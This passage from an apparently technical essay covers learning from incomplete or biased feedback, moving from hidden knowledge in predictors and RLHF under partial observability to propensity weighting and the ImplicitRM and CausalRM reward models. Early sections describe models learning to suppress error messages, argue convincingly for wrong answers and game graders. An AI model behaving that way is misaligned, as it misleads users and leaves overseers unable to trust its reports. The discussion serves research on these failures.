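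The argument assumes that the predictor has information the video lacks. It could hardly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft without somehow representing the picture. A sceptic can reply that a real network may rely on shortcuts and keep no separate record of where the diamond is, and that it's unclear what "knowing" means for a network. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowing, so they consider only clear cases, in which the prediction is right because of a fact that the reporter denies. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about truth from models' internal activations without using labels. Those results make hidden knowledge plausible, but researchers can check them only on questions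 whose answers they know.

Another assumption is that better labels won't separate the two reporters. People could install more cameras, or one person could secretly tamper with the camera and supply the correct answer. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would then get some training cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues reply that a better simulator could consider every trick a person might think of, answer all these cases correctly, and still miss tricks beyond human understanding. AI assistants could widen that understanding, but training a system that explains its predictions may take far more resources than training one that only makes them. Each improvement helps with more cases, but people disagree about whether enough improvements would cover everything that a powerful system might exploit.

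Finally, the argument assumes that nothing else in training reliably favours the translator. This is easy to doubt, since looking up an answer seems simpler than modelling a person. Christiano and colleagues consider several preferences that a developer could build into training:

| Developer favours reporters that are | Why this might select the translator | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
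| Simple | The simulator has to contain a model of a whole person | A person's complexity is fixed, while translation may get harder as the predictor grows |
| Fast | The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done | The training questions may be easy enough to simulate a person cheaply |
| Independent of the finished video | The simulator needs to know what the person will see | What the person will believe may be clear early on |
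| Consistent across similar cases | A simple simulator admits visible tampering and denies invisible tampering | A more elaborate simulator could also give consistent answers |

They are less sure of their replies about speed and consistency, and call the one about consistency "very far from watertight".

Christiano and colleagues show that ordinary training could produce a simulator, but they don't estimate how often it would. They reject any method that fails in one conceivable case, because a method that works today might fail once systems can outsmart people. Someone who cares about the likely outcome can accept all their counterexamples and still expect training to produce a translator, a result that Christiano and colleagues also find plausible at first sight. Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

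*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight of each example was, then asking it after release to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. No training example comes from such an evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate, and it might answer as if for a slightly better-informed person instead of giving the true answer.

### A rater who sees only the log

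Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a related result about RLHF. Let s be everything that happens during a task, G(s) its true value, and O(s) the part that the rater observes. The rater has beliefs B about what might have happened, and judges by the average value under those beliefs:

$$G_{obs}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

If raters compare outcomes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that doesn't account for what they couldn't see learns G_obs, up to an added constant. More comparisons only improve its estimate of how good the outcomes look to the raters.

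One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. In this version, which uses invented numbers, the rater sees only a log. When the log is empty, the rater believes there is a 20% chance that the installation failed and the error was suppressed, and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried to install anything.

| What happens | Log | True value | Value to the rater |
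|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | Success message | 10 | 10 |
| Installation fails, error shown | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation fails, error suppressed | Empty | −10 | −2 |
| No attempt | Empty | 0 | −2 |

A suppressed failure is the worst outcome because the user carries on as if nothing had gone wrong. Yet raters would choose the empty log over the error message 88% of the time. If installation works half the time, an assistant that shows errors is worth 3 points on average and looks worth 3 to raters. An assistant that suppresses errors is worth 0 but looks worth 4, so RLHF trains the assistant to suppress them.

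The outcome depends on how much the rater trusts an empty log. If the rater thought an empty log had more than a 40% chance of hiding a failure, showing errors would look better than hiding them. Lang and colleagues point out that the gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly. Suppressing errors helps the assistant only while raters haven't realised how often it does so.

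Their main theorem covers any task in which events fully determine what the rater sees. For a policy π, let V be its average true value and V_obs its average apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates outcomes and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Then

$$V_{obs}(\pi) = V(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose RLHF produces the policy that looks best, and this policy looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse. Then E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for the RLHF policy, so it has higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", although the proof doesn't assume any intention to deceive. In the example, average overestimation rises from 0 to 4.

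The other failure is "overjustification", in which a system wastes effort proving that it did well. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points if it leaves no log and 8 if the user has to scroll through a long one. A rater who thinks an empty log means success only half the time, and who counts a failure to install as 0, will give the empty log 5 points. RLHF then teaches the assistant to produce the long log.

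A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could try to correct for them, but may still not be able to recover the rater's true values. In the first example, the feedback shows that an empty log is worth −2 to the rater. If h is the value of a suppressed failure and n the value of no attempt, the developer learns only that 0.2h + 0.8n = −2. The true values, h = −10 and n = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do h = 10 and n = −5. A developer who chose the second pair would value a suppressed failure as highly as a success.

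Lang and colleagues describe exactly which differences in value remain undetermined, and show that some tasks leave none undetermined. They also simulated four situations, in which ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* applies a similar idea to annotators. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's judgement is likely to match their true preferences. The resulting models give more weight to factuality. The developer still has to work out where annotators are unreliable, and the annotators' judgements alone may not show this.

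### An experiment with hurried raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained a small version of Llama 2 to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. They trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

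In a second experiment, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. Each experiment used 250 questions and compared the language model before and after reinforcement learning. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

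| | Passages, specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first column, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

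In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later found that the reward models in the experiment with passages never saw the passage, and that the language model usually saw only its opening. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When the researchers reran the general-reward version, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

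Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues reply in a version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it.

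The original measurements still show that people approved more wrong answers after training. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this, because a model that can't see the passage has little to learn except how to sound convincing. Lang and colleagues' theory covers a different situation, where the system has information that the rater lacks. Researchers could test this theory by giving the language model the whole passage while withholding it from the reward model, which neither team tried.

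The programming experiment comes closer, because the model received roughly two-thirds of the problems in full and the reward depended on two easy tests. A limit on program length may have made the programs denser and harder to check, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common in the Marketplace benchmark. This is consistent with training having improved how responses looked to evaluators more than how truthful they were.

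Reward models can also disagree with their raters, however. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) studied one trained partly on HH-RLHF, the public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The model gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected in 26% of pairs. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label the pairs. It agreed with people on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. Perhaps the reward model learned little from careless labels and so ranked responses more accurately than its raters did. But the two language models may also agree because they share a bias.

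In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Christiano warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

### Does every missing label have a true value?

Whether a released defendant appears in court is a fact even if nobody records it. Some preferences, however, may form only when someone asks about them, so an unlabelled case may have no Y to recover.

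Ghafouri and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored AI responses out of 100. One person saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They concluded that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They attributed four others to mistakes in the task and one to a real but unsettled view. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the figures don't show how often ordinary ratings don't reflect a real preference.

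The flipped verdicts on 18.6% of prompts come from their other dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, so removing the most inconsistent raters made the verdicts more severe.

This shows that the majority label depends heavily on whose answers count, but not that the stricter verdicts are right. Someone who rates almost every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Consistent raters may also be answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model.

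They report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is evidence against the simpler explanation of carelessness. They also accept that many judgements rest on stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. Even an unstable preference can be informative. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference for A.

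Defining Y as the answer a person would give solves the problem only if the developer also fixes how to ask. One person in PluriHarms gave a rating of 100 to a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. That person has a different Y for each wording, so a label for one is a poor substitute for a label for the other.

### Facts, considered judgements and reactions

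How much a developer should worry about the gap between truth and judgement depends on what the label is supposed to report.

| | Checkable fact | Considered judgement | Raw reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Whether a program passes all its tests | What careful readers conclude without a time limit | Whether a user clicks thumbs-up |
| Before anyone asks | Already settled | May depend on how someone asks | Has not happened yet |
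| Why a quick rating can mislead | The rater overlooks something | The rater is hurried, poorly informed or swayed by the wording | It records the reaction accurately but may say little about quality |
| How to check | Run the tests | Ask again with more time, more information or different wording | Compare it with a fact or a considered judgement |

Wen and colleagues' experiments used a fact as ground truth for programs and considered judgement for passages. A program was correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. For the passages, the correct answer came from three to five people who had read without a time limit. The raters' three-minute verdicts on passages therefore differed from those of better-informed readers, who could themselves be wrong.

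If the developer only wants to predict raw reactions, the gap disappears. Considered judgements are harder, because no test settles them and asking can change them. A developer could have one group of raters judge a few hundred responses in three minutes and another group judge the same responses with no time limit. If the hurried raters consistently favour confident wrong answers, a reward model trained on their verdicts will probably learn to favour those answers too. If the unhurried raters' verdicts change with the wording of the question, more time hasn't produced a settled judgement, and the developer has to decide which wording to use.

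## Correcting for selection with estimated chances of feedback

A company that knows how likely each response was to receive a rating can use those chances to correct its figures. If a thumbs-up had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, the company counts it ten times, because it stands for ten good responses, nine of which nobody rated. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, because each label is weighted by one divided by its propensity, the chance that it would appear.

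In the chatbot example, the weights recover the truth exactly:

| | Ratings | Chance of a rating | Weight | Estimated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good chat | 300 | 10% | 10 | 3,000 |
| Bad chat | 40 | 2% | 50 | 2,000 |
| Good factual | 40 | 1% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Bad factual | 40 | 4% | 25 | 1,000 |

The company would conclude that 60% of chat responses and 80% of factual answers are good. To see why this works in general, write e(X, Y) for the propensity P(S = 1 | X, Y). Then

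$$E\left[\frac{S\,Y}{e(X,Y)} \,\middle|\, X,Y\right] = \frac{Y}{e(X,Y)}\,P(S=1 \mid X,Y) = Y$$

A case with label Y contributes Y/e, where e is its estimated chance of getting a label, and a case without a label contributes zero. On average, these contributions equal the mean label across all cases. A developer training a reward model can likewise divide the loss on each labelled example by e. The weighted loss then equals, on average, the loss the developer would have calculated if every case had a label.

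The method needs correct propensities (the chances that each response gets rated). It also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of response is sometimes rated, because weighting can't make up for ratings that don't exist. Importance weights for a changed policy work in the same way, but a developer can calculate them from the old and new language models, whereas the chance of a rating depends on users' behavior and has to be estimated.

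### Weights that know only the type of response

A company can train a model to predict which responses get a rating, since its log shows X and S for every response. This model estimates P(S = 1 | X), but not how the propensity varies with quality. To estimate that, the company would have to know the quality of responses that nobody rated.

In the chatbot example, such a model would learn that 6.8% of chat responses and 1.6% of factual answers get a rating. Every rated chat response would then have a weight of 14.7 and every rated factual answer a weight of 62.5, whether or not users liked it. Chat would therefore still look 88% good, and factual answers would still look 50% good.

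The same is true of any weights that depend only on X. Labelled cases with the same X get the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the share of good ones among them. A sufficiently flexible reward model therefore learns the same thing with or without the weights. If labels are missing at random, those shares were already right, though the weights can still correct an average over different kinds of response or help a reward model that is too simple to fit every kind. If labels are missing not at random, the weights don't correct the main error.

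The pooled figure does not show this. Without weights, 340 of the 420 ratings are positive, so the chatbot looks 81% good. Weighting by type lowers the estimate to 69%, close to the true figure of 70%. A company that paid experts to check its overall figure would conclude that the correction had worked almost perfectly.

The match is a coincidence. The weighted estimate is 28 points too high for chat and 30 points too low for factual answers, and the errors nearly cancel because each type makes up half the traffic. If chat grew to 80% of the traffic and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise to 81% while the true figure fell to 64%, so the company would think its product was improving when it was getting worse. A reward model trained with the same weights would score chat above factual answers even before the traffic changed. The company would have to check each type separately to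 notice the problem.

### Large weights on rare ratings

Even correct weights can give imprecise estimates. Each of the 40 thumbs-up on factual answers counts 100 times, so six more or fewer clicks, which could easily happen by chance, would change the estimated number of good answers by 600. The 95% confidence interval for the share of good factual answers is about 72% to 86%.

The estimate gets noisier as feedback gets rarer. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about drug interactions, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a rating. There is a 37% chance that nobody rates any of them. If only one answer gets a rating, that rating gets a weight of 1,000 and alone determines the estimate for all 1,000 answers. The method is unbiased, meaning its errors would average out over many such logs, but the company has only one log.

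### Combining weights with predictions

The doubly robust estimator adds a model m(X) that predicts Y. It starts from the prediction for every case, then uses the labelled cases to correct the predictions:

$$\hat{E}[Y] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(X_i) + \frac{S_i\,(Y_i - m(X_i))}{\hat e(X_i)}\right]$$

Here ê is the estimated propensity. If labels are missing at random, the average error for cases with a given X is

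$$\left(\frac{e(X)}{\hat e(X)} - 1\right)\big(P(Y=1 \mid X) - m(X)\big)$$

The first factor is zero if the propensity is right, and the second is zero if the prediction is right, so the developer needs only one of the two to be correct. If the propensity is off by a tenth and the prediction by ten percentage points, the result is off by about one percentage point. Good predictions also reduce the variance, because the large weights then multiply small prediction errors instead of whole labels.

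Take the variant of the chatbot example in which users rate 10% of chat responses and 2% of factual answers, whatever their quality:

| | Chat | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good responses | 60% | 80% |
| Correct propensities, but m predicts 50% for everything | 60% | 80% |
| Correct predictions, but ê is 5% for everything | 60% | 80% |
| Both mistakes together | 70% | 62% |

With both mistakes, the ranking is wrong.

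The name "doubly robust" can mislead, because both ways the estimator can be correct require labels to be missing at random. In the original example, a prediction model trained on the ratings would predict 88% for chat and 50% for factual answers. Its errors on the rated responses would average zero, so the correction would add nothing and the estimator would return the same two figures.

In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen and colleagues separate identification from estimation. A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, and it makes sense to ask how to estimate it well only once it is identified. They suggest stating the assumptions and using sensitivity analysis to address identification. They recommend doubly robust methods for estimation, because errors in estimated propensities and predictions can otherwise carry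 over into the result.

### Logs that contain only positive feedback

Many logs record when users copy or heart a response, but nothing that marks a response as bad. If a developer weighted the copied responses and ignored the rest, a reward model could minimise its loss by predicting that every response is good.

A solution comes from recommender systems. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that people click on an item if they have seen it and find it relevant. For a chatbot, e(X) is now the chance that a good response receives a positive reaction. The method counts a response without a reaction as one bad response, and a response with a reaction as 1/e(X) good responses and 1 − 1/e(X) bad ones. The second number is negative, which offsets some of the good responses that the method counted as bad because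 they received no reaction.

For example, a thumbs-up on a factual answer counts as 100 good answers and −99 bad ones, and an answer without a thumbs-up counts as one bad answer. The 40 thumbs-up therefore give the correct count of 4,000 good answers. Subtracting 40 × 99 = 3,960 from the 4,960 answers without a thumbs-up gives the correct count of 1,000 bad answers.

The variance is again a problem. Saito and colleagues show that it is proportional to γ(1/e − γ), where γ is the probability that a response is good and e is the probability that a user reacts to a good response. If 70% of responses are good and users react to 0.1% of the good ones, close to the rate of hearts on Meta AI, a company would need about 3,300 times as many responses to get the same precision as if users reacted to every good one.

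A common way to reduce variance is to set a minimum propensity, which limits the weights but introduces bias. With a minimum of 2%, each thumbs-up on a factual answer would count as 50 good answers instead of 100. The company would then estimate that 40% of factual answers and 60% of chat responses are good, and would again wrongly rank chat responses higher.

Saito and colleagues tested their method on data from a music service, using ratings of randomly chosen songs as the test set. The method improved one measure of the top five recommendations by 20.4% over a rival method that gives more weight to songs people have probably seen. Among the less popular half of the songs, the gain over the best rival was 11.8%, although that rival was better at choosing the single top song.

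This is useful evidence because real people produced both the biased data and the random test. However, the researchers estimated each song's propensity from its popularity. People may play a song often because they like it, so popularity combines the song's propensity with how much people like it, which the method is supposed to separate.

### One observed rate and two unknowns

Weighting positive reactions requires e(X), but the log records only how often people react, which is e(X) multiplied by the chance that the response is good.

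A thumbs-up rate of 6% could mean that 60% of responses are good and users react to 10% of the good ones. It could also mean that 30% are good and users react to 20% of those, or that 6% are good and users react to all of them. More data would not show which explanation is right.

The same difficulty arises in medicine. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) points out that a patient without a recorded diagnosis may have a low chance of being ill or a low chance of receiving a diagnosis, and the record fits both equally well. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) shows that if either chance is known, dividing the observed rate by it gives the other.

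Computer scientists call this kind of problem positive-unlabelled learning. Without a thumbs-down, the company has one number and two unknowns for each kind of response, so it needs an assumption from outside the log.

### Assumptions that separate quality from reactions

Researchers have proposed several, and they lead to very different conclusions from the same log. In the chatbot example, users give a thumbs-up to 6% of chat responses and 0.8% of factual answers:

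| Assumption | Chat | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Users react to every good response | 6% | 0.8% |
| Each type is either always good or always bad | 100% | 100% |
| Users react equally often to all good responses, and the best type is always good | 100% | 13% |
| Users react to good responses more often if the type is more often good, in exact proportion, and the best type is always good | 100% | 37% |
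| Reactions to good responses depend only on type, and the company knows some good responses of each type | 60% | 80% |

The assumption in the last row is a version of one in Bekker and Davis (2018), *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. They assume that the chance of a label depends on only some of the recorded features, perhaps because the labeller couldn't see the others. They also assume that, for every combination of those features, some cases are certain to be positive. Their example is a web page with a "buy" button, which is commercial whatever else is on it.

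For a chatbot, these cases might be factual answers that match an answer key. If users give a thumbs-up to 1% of them, the company can divide 0.8% by 1% and conclude that 80% of factual answers are good. This works only if users are as likely to give a thumbs-up to the checked answers as to other good ones. They may not be, because questions with an answer key are often easy.

The restriction to some features isn't enough by itself to resolve the ambiguity, although *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* describes it as doing so. Suppose users react to 10% of good chat responses, and the chance that a chat response is good ranges from 20% to 60% depending on its other features. Thumbs-up rates in the log then range from 2% to 6%. The rates would be the same if users reacted to 6% of good chat responses and the chance that a response is good ranged from 33% to 100%. The restriction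 therefore lets us rank chat responses against each other but not compare them with factual answers, which is why Bekker and Davis also need the cases that are certain.

They also noticed that an algorithm can explain the data perfectly by setting every propensity to 1 and treating every case without feedback as bad. Their own algorithm, which alternates between estimating quality and propensity, avoids this by shrinking the propensities a little in each round, though this doesn't guarantee that it finds the right answer. A follow-up, *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), reports accurate propensity estimates in its experiments. But Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, object that infinitely many combinations of quality and propensity fit the data, so an algorithm that looks only for a good fit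 may return any of them.

Gerych and colleagues prove that either of two sets of assumptions is enough. One is that the features determine whether a case is positive, as in the second row of the table. This is more reasonable when X contains the full text of an answer to a factual question than when X is a crude feature like type, as in the table. The other is the proportional rule in the fourth row, which suits annotators who label objects in photographs and overlook the blurred ones. It doesn't suit the chatbot, whose users react least to the type that is most often good.

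Choosing the wrong assumption can lead to many more errors. In one of their simulations, where the proportional rule was true, the method that assumed it misclassified 25% of a standard census dataset, while the method that made the other assumption misclassified 75%.

### Two curves that can swap places

Another approach is to assume a mathematical form for both factors. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) assumes that quality and propensity each follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the features. It proves that only one pair of curves then fits the data. But the two curves are multiplied together, and swapping them gives the same product, so the data don't show which curve describes quality.

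They choose by assuming that the quality curve has the larger coefficients in total. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, make the same assumption. The proof needs some rule of this kind, but there is no general reason to think that quality varies more than people's willingness to react.

In the chatbot example, quality varies only between 60% and 80%, while users are ten times as likely to react to a good chat response as to a good factual answer. Using the rule, the company would therefore mistake the chance of a reaction for quality and conclude that 10% of chat responses and 1% of factual answers are good. The theorem doesn't apply with only two types, but a log with many more features could have the same problem.

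In practice, the algorithms' results also depend on their starting values. Furmańczyk and colleagues start the propensity halfway between the observed rate and 100%. For the chatbot, that gives starting values of 53% for chat and 50.4% for factual answers, when the true values are 10% and 1%. Rejchel and colleagues estimate the propensity from the unlabelled cases that look most likely to be positive, which helps only if the algorithm can already identify those cases.

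Both teams report that their methods did at least as well as earlier ones, and Furmańczyk and colleagues got similar results on artificial data that followed a different curve. The results are encouraging, but in all these experiments the researchers started with fully labelled data and hid labels by a rule they had chosen.

Errors in the estimated propensity matter most when the propensity is small. If the true value is 10% and the estimate is 10.5%, the weights are about 5% too low. If the true value is 1% and the estimate is 0.5%, the weights are twice as large as they should be, and the 40 thumbs-up would imply 8,000 good answers out of 5,000. According to *PUe* (2026), the bias can become large when an incorrect propensity is close to zero. The paper's method rescales the weights, which prevents an impossible total but can't correct a mistaken ratio between two types of response.

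### How ImplicitRM works

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* applies these ideas to language models. Its method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy appears only if the response is good and the user is inclined to copy, which puts each response in one of four groups:

| Group | Response | User | Copy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Good | Inclined to copy | Yes |
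| Negative and active | Bad | Inclined to copy | No |
| Positive and passive | Good | Not inclined to copy | No |
| Negative and passive | Bad | Not inclined to copy | No |

A copied response must belong to the first group. A response without a copy could belong to any of the others, so ImplicitRM estimates a probability for each. It uses two small networks on top of the same frozen language model. One predicts the probability q that the response is good, and the other predicts the probability t that the user is inclined to copy. Training repeats these steps:

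1. Calculate q and t for a batch of responses.
2. For each response without a copy, use q and t to calculate the probability of each of the three possible groups. The probability that it is good but the user is passive, for example, is q(1 − t)/(1 − qt).
3. Hold these probabilities fixed while adjusting the networks.
4. Move q towards the total probability of the two groups with good responses, and t towards the total probability of the two groups with active users.

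The first network then serves as the reward model. The researchers tested it on three public datasets that already had a score for every response. They converted the scores to good or bad, hid most of the information to imitate a log of copies, and measured how well each method predicted the original labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

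| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting silence as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, and the basic doubly robust method did worse on two of the datasets. According to the paper, both methods were designed for data with real negative labels, and the researchers had to adapt them by treating missing feedback as a negative label. Reweighting those labels can't turn a false negative into a positive. The version of Saito and colleagues' estimator with negative counts is meant to avoid this mistake.

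### What the unbiasedness theorem guarantees

The paper proves that if the group probabilities are correct, ImplicitRM's training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss with complete labels. The proof is sound, but calculating the correct probabilities requires the true q and t, and a developer who had the true q would already have the reward model.

What happens if the probabilities are wrong? Suppose that for some kind of response the copy rate is h, and that the networks have reached any pair of values with qt = h. The new target for q, averaged over responses with and without a copy, is

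$$h + (1-h)\,\frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt} = qt + q(1-t) = q$$

The update leaves q unchanged, and the same calculation shows that it leaves t unchanged. If the copy rate is 6%, a model with estimates of 60% and 10% will keep them, but so will a model with estimates of 30% and 20%. The theorem shows that the right answer is stable once training has found it, but wrong answers with the same product are just as stable.

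The likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the log, also stays the same if q and t swap roles. In Furmańczyk and colleagues' method, the assumption about coefficients distinguishes them. The appendix to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* describes no way to do this for ImplicitRM. The two networks have the same design, with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the formulas for the groups treat q and t alike. Random starting weights would make the networks differ but contain no information about which one should represent quality.

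If both networks started at 50% for every response and received equivalent updates, they would stay equal and settle at the square root of the copy rate. In the chatbot example, with thumbs-up in place of copies, that gives 24% for chat and 9% for factual answers. Both figures are higher than the raw rates, but the ranking is still wrong.

A developer could remove the ambiguity by giving the second network only features that affect whether people copy, such as their device, and by adding responses of known quality. The log would then contain the kind of outside information that Bekker and Davis require.

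### No users in the experiment

ImplicitRM predicted the original labels better than its competitors, so the reward network must have learned something about quality. But the researchers simulated the copies instead of collecting them from users, and the way they did so makes the problem much easier than the one that motivates the paper.

The simulation gave every good response a 100% chance of a user action and every bad one a 50% chance. The 50% chance has no effect, because a bad response never produces a copy in the paper's model. The simulation then randomly hid or restored positive feedback until a chosen share of the good responses had it. As described, this gave every good response the same chance of producing a copy, whatever its topic or style.

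Bekker and Davis show that, under this condition, even treating every response without feedback as bad gives the right ranking. The ImplicitRM paper's example, in which users copy good factual answers but rarely copy conversational ones, violates the condition. The experiment therefore tests whether ImplicitRM handles good responses that nobody copied, but not whether it handles users copying some kinds of good response more than others.

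The competing methods' results fit this reading. The researchers criticise many of these methods for assuming that users react equally to all good responses, but on each dataset the best competing method achieved 83% to 88% of ImplicitRM's improvement over the uncorrected model. R² fell when the researchers stopped the propensity network from learning, which they took as evidence that propensities vary. In a simulation where propensities don't vary among good responses, the fall may only mean that the frozen network's estimates were too high or too low overall.

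R² exaggerates the benefit for reinforcement learning, which depends mostly on the ranking. Suppose half of all responses are good, users copy half of the good ones and none of the bad ones, and a model recognises good responses perfectly. If it counts silence as bad, it will predict 50% for every good response and 0% for every bad one. Its ranking is perfect, but its R² is 0.5. Taking the square root of its predictions would raise R² to 0.83 without changing the ranking. Some of ImplicitRM's gain could come from this kind of rescaling. The paper doesn't report how closely the propensity network's predictions match the simulated propensities, which would help show whether the method had separated the two factors.

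Rescaling probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also used the reward models to train language models, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. Training with ImplicitRM produced a safety score of 0.93 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 0.84 for the uncorrected reward model and 0.91 for the best competitor. The training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, so scores that are only too low should have little effect, and the better result suggests that ImplicitRM also ranked responses more accurately. However, training lasted only 20 steps, another language model judged safety, and the reward came from the same simulated copies.

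In a harder test with the same datasets, simulated users would copy good factual answers ten times as often as good conversation. If ImplicitRM still ranked the two correctly, something other than the likelihood must have favoured the right answer. A test with real users would need records of what they copied and a separate measure of whether they were satisfied. It would also show how often people copy a bad answer, perhaps to complain about it, which the method assumes never happens.

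### CausalRM and mistaken clicks

*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, accounts for mistakes in the feedback as well as selection. Its training loss includes a model of how the mistakes arise, so that on average it matches the loss from error-free labels. The method then weights each example by the inverse of its estimated chance of receiving feedback.

Such corrections are simple to calculate if the error rates are known. Suppose 5% of raters who like a response click thumbs-down by accident, and 5% of those who dislike it click thumbs-up. If 80% of raters like the response, 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77% of the clicks will be thumbs-up. A company that knows both error rates can work backwards from 77% to 80%. Otherwise, it faces another version of the product problem, because a lower share of thumbs-up could mean worse responses or more accidental clicks.

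Wang and colleagues describe the selection problem as users giving feedback on responses they feel strongly about. They define the propensity as the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response. Weights based on this propensity work if the prompt and response reveal how strongly users will feel, as they may when the response is gushing or insulting. They don't reveal this when the response gives a wrong restaurant address, because the user discovers the error only on arriving. If annoyed users then give feedback more often than satisfied ones, the propensity depends on Y even among responses with the same X, and the weights have the same limitation as the type-only weights in the chatbot example.

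CausalRM improved results by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks. Those gains suggest that the method produces a more useful reward, but safety scores can't show whether the estimated propensities were right. The two corrections also interact. If a user mistakenly clicks thumbs-up on a kind of answer that people rarely rate, and the rating's weight is 100, the mistake counts 100 times.

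## Evaluating a model by comparing strict and lenient decision makers

Propensity weights can't correct for a fact that influenced a decision but was never recorded. However, if several judges handle similar cases, their disagreements can help. Some defendants whom a strict judge would detain are released because a lenient judge was on duty that day, and the court then finds out whether they return.

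### Why a test on released defendants misleads

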